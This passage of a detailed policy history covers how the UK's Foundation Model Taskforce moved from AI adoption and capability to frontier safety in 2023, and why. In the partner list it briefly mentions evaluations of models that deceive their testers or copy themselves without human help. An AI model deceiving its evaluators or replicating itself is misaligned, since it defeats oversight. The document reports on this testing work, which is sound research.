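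But Donelan may have valued safety mainly because people will not use AI they distrust, which is the reason she gave in her next sentence. Elsewhere in the release, the UK government gave the same reason for the taskforce's safety work, which was meant to "support businesses and public trust in these systems and drive their adoption". The spending plans are also better suited to getting AI into use than to researching its dangers.

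Jordan Pieters reached much the same conclusion the next day on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many users worry about catastrophic risks from AI. In *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, Pieters (2023) thought the main motive was economic growth and did not yet know what the government meant by "safety". Given the £900 million for compute, he thought the money was more likely to advance AI capabilities than safety. A commenter replied that the government seemed to have no appreciation of the potential for catastrophe.

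The April text suggests that trust and adoption were the main motive, because the government gave that reason twice and no other. Scully's list came later and does not explain why safety was on it. Adoption and safety often require the same work, since a hospital and a safety researcher both want to know how often a model makes mistakes. They require different work when the danger lies outside the model's intended use. A taskforce that cared only about adoption would have little reason to find out whether a model that summarises patients' notes could also help someone plan a cyberattack, because the answer would not affect the summaries.

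Ministers did not mention dangers of that sort in the release. Even if safety was an equal aim in April, it mostly meant that AI should work reliably and deserve its users' trust, which is quite different from the evaluation of frontier risks that Ian Hogarth described in September.

Because Donelan had counted safety as a capability, ministers could later spend money meant for capability on safety researchers without openly breaking the April promise. There is no sign that she planned this.

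### What April left undecided

Ministers had settled the taskforce's initial funding, its reporting line to Sunak and Donelan, and the target date for the pilots. They would name a chair that summer. Until then, Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, would advise them on developing the taskforce.

The government had no research programme to announce and no list of questions for the taskforce to study. It had not divided the £100 million between infrastructure and procurement, or specified how many years the money had to last. Because it had not defined "sovereign" either, the future chair could reasonably argue for a national model, a large buying programme or a team of safety researchers.

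In July, after Hogarth's appointment, people outside government were still suggesting what the taskforce should do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote one proposal in his own time. *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (Clark, 2023) proposed that the taskforce concentrate on evaluating frontier models, looking for capabilities that nobody yet knew about and exploring whether dangerous ones were possible.

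## The turn to safety in May and June 2023 and the explanations for it

On 12 June 2023 Sunak said that his government was putting more money into AI safety than any other, citing the taskforce's £100 million. He did not mention that seven weeks earlier his ministers had intended the same money for foundation model infrastructure and public procurement.

### From the pause letter to Downing Street

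The public warnings began before the government announced £100 million for the taskforce on 24 April. In late March more than 1,800 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. Ian Hogarth, who did not yet have a government job, also signed it. He explained why in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), an essay that the *Financial Times* published on 13 April.

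Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups and held a small stake in Anthropic. At a dinner in London that February, he asked a researcher how soon there would be artificial general intelligence, a computer system that could produce new scientific knowledge and do any task a person can. The researcher thought it was possible "from now onwards". Hogarth used the term "God-like AI" for a superintelligent machine that learns and develops by itself and might destroy the human race. He accepted that no such machine existed and that nobody could say when one would, but he was angry that a few private companies were racing to build it without democratic oversight.

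He wanted governments to question the companies under oath and ask them for a complete record of the security problems they had found in testing. He complained that only the companies could examine the most powerful models as they were before safety training. His most drastic idea was to confine the research to one highly secure site run by an intergovernmental body like CERN, the particle physics laboratory. A British rival to GPT-4 would not have fit this plan, because it would have added another competitor to the race.

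BusinessCloud reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award for work behind modern AI, left Google in May so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

On 24 May Sunak and Chloe Smith, who was Technology Secretary while Donelan was on leave, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Ministers had not used such language when they announced the taskforce in April, but they kept the aims they had set then. Sunak spoke of advancing AI capability and improving public services, and the three executives agreed to work closely with the taskforce to deliver this. The taskforce would also develop approaches to safety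 that could inform international ones.

Two later accounts of the meeting come from people who were there or knew about it. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) cites two unnamed people, who said that after a polite discussion of the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking to talk about the risks and got each of them to agree that the government could test new models before release. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak remembered the visitors telling him that AI was accelerating, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security. He recalled that the pace "was surprising even to them". Both accounts could be true, but they give different impressions of who was pressing whom.

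TIME's sources also said that Sunak asked the three men why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the declaration came out several days after the meeting. The government's announcement of 7 June dates it to "last week". The declaration was a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by hundreds of scientists and technology executives, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). Sunak may have heard about it in advance, or the sources may have confused two conversations.

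### The summit, the promise of access and a new chair

Sunak announced on 7 June, during a visit to Washington, that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. The government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the extinction warning and said the summit would consider how countries could work together to reduce the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". Hassabis and Amodei praised the plan. The announcement also said that the American data company Palantir was making Britain its European base for AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened offices in London. Ministers still described the taskforce as they had in April, as a way to "build and adopt the next generation of safe AI".

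Five days later, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) set out a three-part strategy of safety research at home, cooperation abroad, and the use of AI to improve people's lives. He put the taskforce and its £100 million under safety research. He put the £900 million for compute under the third part, along with quicker diagnoses for patients and less time on lesson planning for teachers. This separated the taskforce from the capability spending it was supposed to help direct.

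In the same speech he announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". "Early" access presumably meant access before a model's public release, while "priority" access might have meant only being first in the queue for a product already on sale. A week later it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share, according to The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

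Officials did not know what access they would get either. They had negotiated the wording with the companies but had not settled the technical details, TIME reported. They might get the models' weights, which would let them study a model from the inside, or only a link to a model on the company's computers, where its staff could watch the tests. In the following weeks the government asked for the weights. The companies refused, because handing them to one government would invite the same request from others. Officials then realised that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests.

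Even a vague promise from the developers mattered in choosing what the taskforce should do, because testing unreleased models, unlike buying or building AI, required their consent. By 12 June Sunak could at least say that they had agreed.

He named Hogarth as chair on 18 June. Hogarth had publicly asked governments to slow the AI race, and he now controlled a fund that ministers had set up to make Britain a leader in it. That day he invited AI specialists and safety researchers to register their interest in working for him, The Independent reported in *Tech investor Ian Hogarth to chair Government's AI taskforce*. He agreed to give up his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. These included Anthropic, which was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion, The New York Times reported in May 2026. His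 stake would have grown by less than that 225-fold increase, because new share issues would have diluted it. Hogarth called selling an "expensive" choice but the right one.

### How the aims changed between April and June

The table compares the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published on 24 April, with the release about Hogarth's appointment.

| Aim | 24 April | 18 June | Change |
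|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Work with industry on safety and reliability, so that people trust and use AI | "A key focus" for the coming months, with the taskforce doing research itself | Up |
| International rules | Britain as a "global standard bearer for AI safety" | Research to inform "international guardrails" before the summit | Up |
| Access to companies' models | Not mentioned | Early or priority access | New |
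| British capability | "Sovereign" capabilities and world leadership in foundation models | "Help build UK capabilities in foundation models" | Down |
| Public services | Procurement, with the first pilots within six months | A general hope of better services | Down |
| Compute | A "crucial role" in directing about £900 million | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Growth and public confidence | Both aims, with forecasts for productivity and GDP | Both aims, without the forecasts | Kept |
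| Organisation | £100 million, the Vaccine Taskforce model, a direct line to Sunak | The same | Kept |

Word counts roughly show the shift in emphasis. "Safety" appears four times in the April release and 16 times in the June one, while "capability" and "capabilities" together fall from eight uses to two. One of those two is from Hogarth, who complained that AI capabilities had accelerated while safety lacked resources.

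The April release mentioned "sovereign" capabilities twice, and the June release did not use the word. Both releases mentioned "infrastructure", but in April it was something for the taskforce to invest in, and in June it meant arrangements that countries might share to keep AI safe. The meaning of safety also broadened, from the reliability of AI in use to "the risks surrounding AI" in general.

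Officially, this changed the taskforce's priorities but not yet its purpose. The government made safety research a key focus "in the coming months", before the summit, and did not cancel the pilots. Ministers still wanted AI in public services. Tech Monitor reported that Jeremy Hunt thought the gains in productivity might pay for tax cuts before the next election, and that the health secretary, Steve Barclay, hoped to get more out of the NHS without hiring more staff. A reader in June could reasonably have expected the taskforce to return to its work on public services after the summit.

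### Five explanations

Ministers did not publish their reasons for the change, so the explanations depend on how well each fits the dates and the documents.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity with April | The June aims already in the April text, with similar weight | Documents |
| Warnings from researchers and companies | A change soon after the warnings, with ministers citing them | Documents and later accounts |
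| An international role after Brexit | Ministers using safety to gain influence abroad, and bringing in Brexit | Documents for the role, inference about Brexit |
| Advisers already concerned with safety | Advisers in post before the change, with some sign that they helped to cause it | Documents for their posts, mostly inference about the first decision |
| The cost of competing | Ministers giving up on British models as they learned the price | Inference |

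### Continuity with April

The best evidence for continuity is Donelan's claim in April that safety was "exactly what this taskforce will prioritise". Ministers also named safety as one of the taskforce's three purposes in a written answer to Parliament on 10 May.

But capability came first in that answer. Scully's answer of 24 May, the day of the Downing Street meeting, was about uses of AI, and ministers were still talking about building and adopting it on 7 June. If ministers had always intended a safety taskforce, this was not apparent to observers such as Pieters, who had seen economic growth as the main motive.

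Continuity also does not explain why other aims became less prominent. Ministers could cite Donelan's sentence to justify spending more on safety, but it gave them no reason to stop mentioning procurement or the six-month deadline. Something else must explain why they wanted the change.

### Warnings from researchers and companies

This explanation is the best documented, because ministers cited the warnings. They referred on 7 June to the extinction statement, and Sunak also told London Tech Week that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us". Outside government, a commentary on the media law blog Inforrm described Sunak as apparently "jolted" into action by claims of an existential threat.

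Public alarm cannot be the whole cause, because the pause letter had been public for almost a month and Hogarth's essay for eleven days when ministers announced the £100 million, and they still put capability first. Both may have come too late to change a plan that dated from mid-March. They may also have helped to get safety into the April text, because ministers had not linked it to the taskforce before then. But ministers added reliability and public trust in April, which were not the main worries of people asking for a pause.

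The extinction statement came too late to have started the turn, because Sunak and the company heads had already discussed existential threats on 24 May. According to TIME, he invited them to the summit at that meeting. The statement probably made it easier to present the summit to the public as a response to an urgent problem.

The private warnings fit the dates better. Hassabis also briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to New Statesman (2026). A prime minister could dismiss the pause letter more easily than the warnings of Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. Hogarth conceded that some of the letter's signatures were fake and that some researchers disagreed with how it used their work, and the leading researcher Yann LeCun mocked it on Twitter. The three company heads were building the systems they warned about and had no obvious wish for a pause.

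The meeting of 24 May is therefore the most likely turning point, though the evidence for its importance comes mostly from memories recorded long afterwards. Sunak has reason to remember it as a starting point, because he counts the institute among his achievements and has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The joint statement is better evidence because it dates from that day. It confirms that the danger to human existence was discussed, but it does not mention testing models before release, which TIME's sources recalled as an outcome of the meeting.

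### An international role after Brexit

Sunak openly wanted the prestige of leading on AI. He told London Tech Week that he hoped to make Britain "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported on the eve of his talks with President Biden that he hoped for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre like CERN.

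Brexit's role is less certain. The UK government said on 7 June that leaving the European Union allowed Britain to act "more quickly and agilely" on AI, but it described this as an advantage, not as a reason for holding a summit. Reporters were the ones who treated Brexit as a motive. Ada Derana's *UK to host world's first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described Sunak as fighting an often uphill battle to show that Britain still mattered after Brexit. He may well have felt that way, but Britain had left the EU more than three years earlier, so Brexit cannot explain why the change came in June. The G7 summit in Hiroshima in May is a more likely explanation for the timing, because the leaders there had just agreed to take a shared approach to AI.

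Wanting influence abroad does not by itself explain the turn to safety either, because a successful British language model would also have brought prestige. But such a model would have given Sunak little to discuss with other governments, which had their own companies to promote. Governments could meet to discuss dangers that crossed borders, and the host country did not need a leading AI company of its own. Once Sunak had announced the summit, he also needed people who could tell his guests what the dangers were, and the taskforce was the obvious place to put them. This would explain why ministers changed their description of the taskforce only after 7 June. No document confirms this, but it is the simplest explanation for the change over those five days.

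### Advisers already concerned with safety

Two advisers were in place before the change. The government named Matt Clifford the taskforce's interim adviser on 24 April. That month Nitarshan Rajkumar, an AI researcher recruited by Donelan, paused his PhD to join DSIT. Hogarth later wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" Britain's efforts on frontier AI safety. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's biography, *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, calls him a co-founder of the institute and a co-creator of the summit. Henry de Zoete advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street from 2023 to 2024, and the UK government's biography, *Henry De Zoete*, credits him with leading work on both the institute and the summit.

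These accounts are good evidence that advisers shaped what the government did about safety, but weaker evidence that they persuaded Sunak to care about it. Clifford was already advising ministers when they were emphasising capability in April. Rajkumar's biography also credits him with the supercomputing programme, so he was not promoting safety at the expense of capability. Hogarth, the adviser with the most dramatic public views, took up his post after Sunak had recast the £100 million as safety funding. His appointment confirmed the change of direction, although Sunak may have consulted him before announcing the change.

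By September 2023, press reports had linked several of these people to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members give priority to catastrophic risks from AI. The reports focused on funding. Open Philanthropy, a large donor in the movement, had given $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, and $1 million to the Cambridge professor who supervised Rajkumar's PhD. In June, Clifford told a conference of effective altruists in London that anyone who cared about AI safety should explore joining the government or going there on secondment. Three of the four partner organisations that the taskforce announced in September had received money from donors in the movement.

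The government disputed the movement's influence on its AI policy, and a spokesperson said Clifford was not part of the movement's core. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who does identify as an effective altruist, said groups like his had been petitioning governments for years. He was not sure they had got any better at it, and thought instead that the world had got worse.

Shared donors show that people moved in the same circles, as would be expected in a small field. Showing that they influenced the decision would require evidence of advice that one of them gave before 12 June and that Sunak followed. Clifford's remarks in June are, if anything, evidence against such influence. He told the conference that most people in policy did not know the arguments about AI risk, and warned that talk of an apocalypse was usually a poor way to persuade them. The September partnerships came three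 months after the change, so they cannot have caused it. The movement's clearest contribution was more indirect. It had paid for researchers and organisations to study extreme risks, and so had funded much of the expertise that ministers found when they went looking in June.

### The cost of competing

The cost of building a leading model gave ministers a good reason to lose interest in doing so. Hogarth noted in April that at least eight organisations had together raised $20 billion to pursue artificial general intelligence. That was about £16 billion, or 160 times the taskforce's fund. He also expected models trained in 2024 to use up to 100 times as much compute as the largest existing models.

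There is no sign, however, that ministers learned the price in May. The approximate costs were already public in April, when the government chose the word "sovereign" anyway, and the more careful estimates by Epoch and by Girolami and Wooldridge appeared only after Hogarth's appointment. Ministers also had not committed themselves to a national model that they now had to abandon. Cost is also a poor explanation for the silence about the pilots, which were the cheap part of the April plan.

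Sunak may also have been cautious about backing British models because he was never keen to choose a British champion. In a later interview with PoliticsHome, he was suspicious of a Labour fund for British AI because it involved "picking winners", though he saw the value of backing companies that might become national assets. He may have thought the same way in 2023, but he had put his name to the April announcement, so the interview proves little about what changed.

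Cost helps explain why safety was attractive. By Hogarth's count, fewer than 100 people worked on alignment (research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the main AI companies in 2021. If each cost £200,000 a year, the taskforce's money could have employed 100 of them for five years. Sunak could therefore claim on 12 June to be spending more than any other government on AI safety, which he could not have claimed about British language models. This probably appealed to a prime minister who wanted to lead the world in something, though that is an inference from the arithmetic and his choice of boast.

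### The charge that the companies steered the government

Some critics accepted that the companies' warnings had worked and objected to their influence. Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, argued that talk of "frontier" models made the large technology companies seem indispensable to the discussion because they built them. She also feared that it distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and the misuse of personal data. In its reply to the pause letter, an institute founded by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru had made the related charge that companies used "hype" about existential danger to attract attention and capital.

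Andrea Miotti of Conjecture, an AI safety company, spoke of "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control the people who are supposed to restrain it. He thought close ties with the AI companies had made effective altruists too subservient to them. Conjecture took the extreme dangers seriously, unlike Gebru's institute, which thought they were exaggerated. If Miotti was right, the companies' influence would have made the government too lenient about those dangers.

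Google DeepMind replied that it was focused on advancing safe and responsible AI. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. Michael Levine of Open Philanthropy denied that the movement served the companies' interests. He said people inspired by effective altruism had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and many of the groups his organisation funded supported strong regulation over the industry's objections.

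The companies benefited from the events of May and June. They gained a direct line to the Prime Minister, their promise of access was voluntary and vague, and they kept control of their model weights. A state-backed British model that might have competed with them also became less likely. But the government had already decided against new AI laws in its March White Paper, so the companies did not need to frighten Sunak to get light regulation. The April plan could also have increased their sales, since the pilots would probably have used American models.

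TIME reported that Sunak brought up the risks himself, which surprised his visitors. This makes a deliberate campaign by the companies at the meeting less likely, though they may still have influenced him, since their leaders had spoken publicly about extreme dangers for months. Hogarth would also be a strange choice for a government that the companies controlled. Two months before his appointment, he had proposed turning the leading companies into an intergovernmental organisation, which would have taken away the profits that critics accused them of protecting.

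Sunak's later job at Anthropic has given the charge a new form. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in expectation of the role. It counts one meeting with the company, the 24 May discussion, and says he may also have encountered it at large events. That is a reasonable answer to an accusation of corruption, but persuasion is harder to rule out, because Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could have fully believed their warning and still known that it suited them.

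## The taskforce under Ian Hogarth and its renaming in September 2023

When Ian Hogarth took over the taskforce, it had £100 million in funding, one researcher and a summit to prepare for. He ran it as a "start-up inside government" and published progress reports. The first came out on 7 September 2023, 11 weeks after he started, and the second on 30 October, two days before the summit.

### The mission and the new name

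In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report, Hogarth began his case for its mission with the growing abilities of AI models. A model that writes software nearly as well as a person could make cyberattacks easier, and one that is good at biology could make biological attacks easier. He thought that managing these risks required technical tests, and that a "neutral third party" had to develop them so that AI companies would not be assessing their own models.

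A neutral third party can be outside government. The non-profit ARC Evals had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic before they released models, checking whether the systems could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Hogarth explained five days later why he wanted testers inside the state, telling the Communications and Digital Committee that Britain already employed experts in stopping cyber and biological attacks. The AI companies had been working out the security implications of their software without these experts.

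His only stated reason for the new name was "these potentially significant frontier risks". In a written statement on 19 September, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers said they had renamed the taskforce, "explicitly acknowledging its role in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI", including risk from systems that might threaten public safety and global security.

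By that account, the new name reflected work already under way and removed nothing from the taskforce's remit. Ministers added that its researchers and civil servants would "strengthen UK AI capability" and deliver uses of frontier models in the public sector. Hogarth made a similar promise, reported in Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* (2023), that his team's efforts would strengthen the country's AI sector.

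All three of the April aims therefore officially survived the renaming, but the new name suited only safety, since public services can often do without a frontier model. In April, ministers said the £100 million would help Britain "build and adopt" safe AI, but in September they described its original purpose as helping Britain "adopt" it. The shorter wording may be only an abbreviation, though Hogarth was not spending the money on building models either.

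### From three years of experience to 150

The taskforce's only researcher at first, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience in the field. By 7 September its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience. Hogarth proposed using this total to measure state capacity, meaning the government's own expertise and means to act. On 12 September he told the Lords that the team had ten people with real frontier expertise, including some with PhDs and some professors. By 30 October the total had reached 150 years, and Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report that the team's capacity had tripled.

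The figures do show that a government could hire such people, which was not obvious. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said in May that nobody in government could get AI right. Hogarth told peers that private employers were offering his candidates ten times as much to stay. He still recruited people with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety organisations. Yarin Gal, an Oxford machine-learning professor, became research director, and Jade Leung left OpenAI, where she had led work on governing very advanced AI.

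Combined years of experience are a crude measure of capacity. One professor with 21 years counts the same as seven researchers with three years each, although seven people can run more tests. Hogarth did not explain how he counted part-timers such as Gal, who kept his post at Oxford.

The taskforce's staff probably grew by less than its "capacity" did that autumn, because the new recruits had longer careers behind them. The first ten people had 50 years of experience between them, an average of five each. At that average, 150 years in October would mean 30 people, yet the taskforce's successor counted only "more than 30" technical researchers the following May. It is less likely that hiring nearly stopped for those seven months.

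The measure also counts the taskforce's inputs rather than its outputs. Hogarth did not name any model that his team had tested in either report. At the end of October he was still working with the companies "to secure" the access they had promised in June.

Neil Lawrence, who sat on the same panel as Hogarth at the Lords hearing, disputed the starting figure. He said he felt "a little annoyed" to hear that government lacked expertise, because he had worked with government for seven years and was at the frontier of the technology. Hogarth had counted only the department's own employees, leaving out its academic advisers and the AI specialists in defence and intelligence. Lawrence had a fair point, but Hogarth needed people who could spend weeks probing a model, which advisers who come in for meetings cannot do.

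### The advisory board and the partners

Two of the advisory board's first seven members were AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio had shared a Turing Award with Hinton, and Paul Christiano had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. Three more worked in national security: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Matt Clifford, who was helping to organise the summit, became vice-chair.

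The seventh member, Helen Stokes-Lampard, was a family doctor who had chaired the Royal College of General Practitioners. Hogarth chose her to speak about the use of AI in front-line services. Nobody on the board represented the schools, councils or businesses that ministers had wanted to adopt AI.

Hogarth brought in Ollie Ilott from Sunak's private office to run the civil service side of the taskforce. Ilott had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. Hogarth praised his "General Groves" energy, a reference to the officer who ran the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb.

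The taskforce also worked with 11 outside organisations. It announced six in September, two on 30 October, and the other three, all under contract, in a notice preserved as North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023).

| Partner | Announced | Work for the taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, with Redwood Research and RAND | September | Risks from models just beyond the current frontier |
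| Trail of Bits | September | Cybersecurity risks |
| Collective Intelligence Project | September | Tests of models' effects on society |
| Center for AI Safety | September | Links with the wider scientific community |
| Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty | October | How far AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields |
| Apollo Research | 30 October | Loss of human control over AI, including models that deceive their testers |
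| OpenMined | 30 October | Technical systems for safety research that governments and researchers could share |

Hogarth did not engage any of them to test whether a model worked well in a surgery or a tax office. The AI Council's subgroup had put that sort of testing at the centre of its "proving ground" in April.

The partners' work contributed to the summit, where the taskforce planned ten-minute demonstrations of four dangers: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control, and unpredictable progress. Hogarth also listed the taskforce's help with Isambard-AI, a planned supercomputer in Bristol, as a gain for safety research. He did not mention the public service pilots that ministers had promised by 24 October.

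### The hearing of 12 September

When Hogarth appeared before a Lords committee, Baroness Harding's briefing still used the taskforce's old name. Harding, a Conservative peer who had run the NHS's Covid testing programme, asked him what he hoped to achieve. He said the core objective was state capacity and used IVF as his example. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, had just reminded the committee that 12 years passed between the first successful IVF treatment and the 1990 law regulating it, which gave Mary Warnock time to conduct a careful inquiry. Hogarth argued that Britain managed IVF well because its public sector and universities understood the science. At the frontier of AI, by contrast, private companies had driven most of the progress.

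Harding replied that Warnock was a philosopher, not a biologist. Hogarth's board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and she worried that he was building a team from a single discipline. She thought the great innovations in modern science come from work across disciplines, and she could not see how AI researchers alone would design good safeguards.

Hogarth asked for patience after 11 weeks and said more board members would follow. He cited Stokes-Lampard as someone with a different point of view, and called the link between AI researchers and security experts a first step towards a more diverse group. He also argued that security was an everyday matter, pointing to the WannaCry cyberattack, which he said had cost £90 million and disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts.

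Harding was asking who would decide which harms deserved attention. WannaCry is a good example of a security failure that hurt patients, but it does not answer her question. A board of security officials and AI researchers will naturally start with attacks and runaway systems, and may never consider a benefits office that uses a biased model.

The taskforce hired Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, in October. On 28 November, the Bishop of Leeds asked whether the new AI Safety Institute employed ethicists. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, did not know. One of his officials, Sam Cannicott, told the Communications and Digital Committee that the institute would need ethicists for its work on societal harm, and named Chowdhury. The bishop called this "a utilitarian understanding of ethics".

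### "A sequencing challenge"

Harding also asked whether the taskforce was reducing risks rather than creating opportunities for Britain. "No, not at all", Hogarth said. "It is a sequencing challenge." He said people at the frontier of AI were warning about cyber and biological attacks, and ignoring them could have serious consequences. Once the taskforce had got to grips with the dangers, it could think about the opportunities, and would build capacity in other areas in parallel. He had learned from start-ups that "if you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing".

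This was sensible for a team of ten with seven weeks until a summit. It also reversed the April plan, which set a deadline for the public service pilots but not for safety. Hogarth did not say when the second stage would begin or who would carry it out.

Lawrence gave the committee a reason to doubt that one stage would lead to the next. He said an organisation can adopt a new technology by putting specialists beside the people doing the work, as Amazon did when he was there, or by gathering them in a central group. A central group builds deep expertise quickly, he said, but "really struggles to distribute that expertise" to everyone else. The group he had convened to suggest projects for the taskforce wanted the taskforce's staff to work closely with teams such as those in government call centres. If he was right, ten researchers who were good at testing for biological risks would not later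 become a team that could improve a call centre, and the government would have to hire different people and put them somewhere else.

Lawrence did not oppose security work, but he wondered why the Ministry of Defence was not doing it. He pointed out that the Pentagon led the equivalent American taskforce.

Hogarth still raised sovereignty when the committee discussed open and closed models. He asked whether the government should put sensitive taxpayer data into a system run by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, or into one it controlled. He treated this as one of the problems with closed models and did not say that the taskforce would build an alternative.

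### The money and the French comparison

Asked how he would spend the £100 million, Hogarth said it would go mainly on recruiting AI researchers. Harding said that £100 million buys "quite a lot of them". Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, assumed Hogarth did not mean to spend it all on salaries, and he replied that he was only describing the spending so far. Ten researchers at £200,000 a year each, a generous guess for the public sector, would have cost about £420,000 over 11 weeks, less than half of one per cent of the fund. Hogarth said the project would be a success if the average British person felt safer and saw "a tangible benefit in day-to-day life".

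Lawrence said the money was meant to last five years, which ministers had not mentioned in April. That is £20 million a year, compared with a budget of around £7 billion a year for UKRI, the national research funding agency. He was nervous that such a small sum was getting so much attention, and complained that hardly anyone noticed existing programmes such as the £30 million hub for trustworthy autonomous systems.

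Ben Brooks of Stability AI said that in the time the taskforce had existed, the French government had put €40 million into open-source AI and €500 million into wider innovation in language models. Together that was more than four times the taskforce's budget. Brooks welcomed the taskforce's safety work, but argued that most organisations would need small models that they could inspect and adapt without sending their data abroad. He wanted the state to support such models too.

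His company built open models, so it stood to gain from such a policy. His comparison also leaves out Britain's £900 million for compute, which he called promising but years away. Even so, France was funding something close to what British ministers had described in April, and nobody on the panel could name a British programme of that size for language models.

### How the AI Council closed

While Hogarth was hiring, the department closed two older groups of advisers. The AI Council met for the last time on 21 June, three days after the government announced his appointment. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Council* (2023), a notice of 7 July, gives the members' expiring terms as the reason for the closure. The government promised a "wider group of expert advisers", which would draw on former members and complement the taskforce.

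The members left because their terms expired, and in November Camrose told the Lords why the department had not replaced them. The Council met every quarter, he said, so officials were always preparing for the next meeting or responding to the last one. He argued that a pool of experts they could consult as needed would give them the "agility" that AI required.

More frequent meetings could also have solved that problem. The Council could raise a subject on its own initiative, whereas members of a pool speak when officials ask them to. In June the Council sent the Technology Secretary a letter, which the Cambridge web page *AI Council* lists as a "Letter Warning about Simplistic Narratives around AI". No evidence links the letter to the closure, and the government had already promised in its March White Paper to review the Council's role.

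Dame Wendy Hall, a former member, told the Communications and Digital Committee on 17 October that she had expected to join the pool and had heard nothing since the summer. She thought it healthier for ministers to have advisers they got to know over several years. She said she and her colleagues had supported the taskforce because it was going to consider a sovereign language model. She described its safety work as good but "very narrow", and hoped it would return to the original question.

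### Whether the Council had failed to warn ministers

In a second report, published in June, Tony Blair and William Hague had urged the government to dissolve the AI Council and seek more advice from leading technology companies. They claimed that official advisers had missed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and its use in those models "until ChatGPT was headline news". Carter quoted the passage in *UK Gov Establishing "Wider Group of Expertise" In Lieu of AI Council*, which reported the Council's closure.

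Hall rejected the charge, saying, "It is not the case that we did not see it coming." She said the Council had written in 2022 to the minister, who she thought was George Freeman, and that its members had had plans for sovereign capability before ChatGPT appeared.

The December 2022 memo partly supports Hall, but ChatGPT was already out by then, and the memo does not prove that the Council had warned ministers earlier. Lawrence told peers that he first tried to give advice in this area "way back" in September, presumably September 2022. A document from that month would help Hall's case if one came to light.

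Camrose defended the Council, which the government had closed that summer. He told the Lords that it would not be fair to say the Council had failed to provide up-to-date information, and regretted that anyone had got that impression. His official Lizzie Greenhalgh credited the Council and other experts with driving the creation of the taskforce.

### The data ethics centre loses its board

The second group to close was the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that helped organisations use data and AI responsibly. The board last met on 5 September and closed on 9 September, though the centre survived. The closure came two days after the taskforce was renamed and three days before Harding asked Hogarth why he had no ethicist.

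The minutes of that meeting (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023) contain the clearest official definition of safety from this period. Board members complained that "AI safety" was ambiguous, and staff replied that, for the taskforce and the summit, it meant "long-term frontier risks concerning AI". In April, Donelan had used "safety" mainly to mean that systems were reliable enough for the public to trust.

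The board worried that the summit's framing would divide people who worked on AI. Members also feared that the "AI Summit and Taskforce surge" would leave the centre with too few staff to develop a standard for public bodies to disclose how they use algorithms in decisions. This is direct evidence that other work on AI was competing with the taskforce and the summit for civil servants, though the minutes do not record how many moved.

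The department did not announce the closure. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* revealed it later that month. Lawrence, the board's interim chair, said nobody had discussed it with him beforehand and he had "strong suspicions" about it. Another member, speaking anonymously, said the taskforce was concerned with generative AI and long-term security, while the centre looked at "actual tools that are being used". According to The Record, Britain was already using such technology, for example to predict welfare fraud and analyse sexual crime convictions.

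The department again cited fixed terms and a wider group of experts. Camrose repeated this in an answer on 17 October, reported in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023). In November he told the Lords that the board, like the Council, had tied the department to quarterly meetings.

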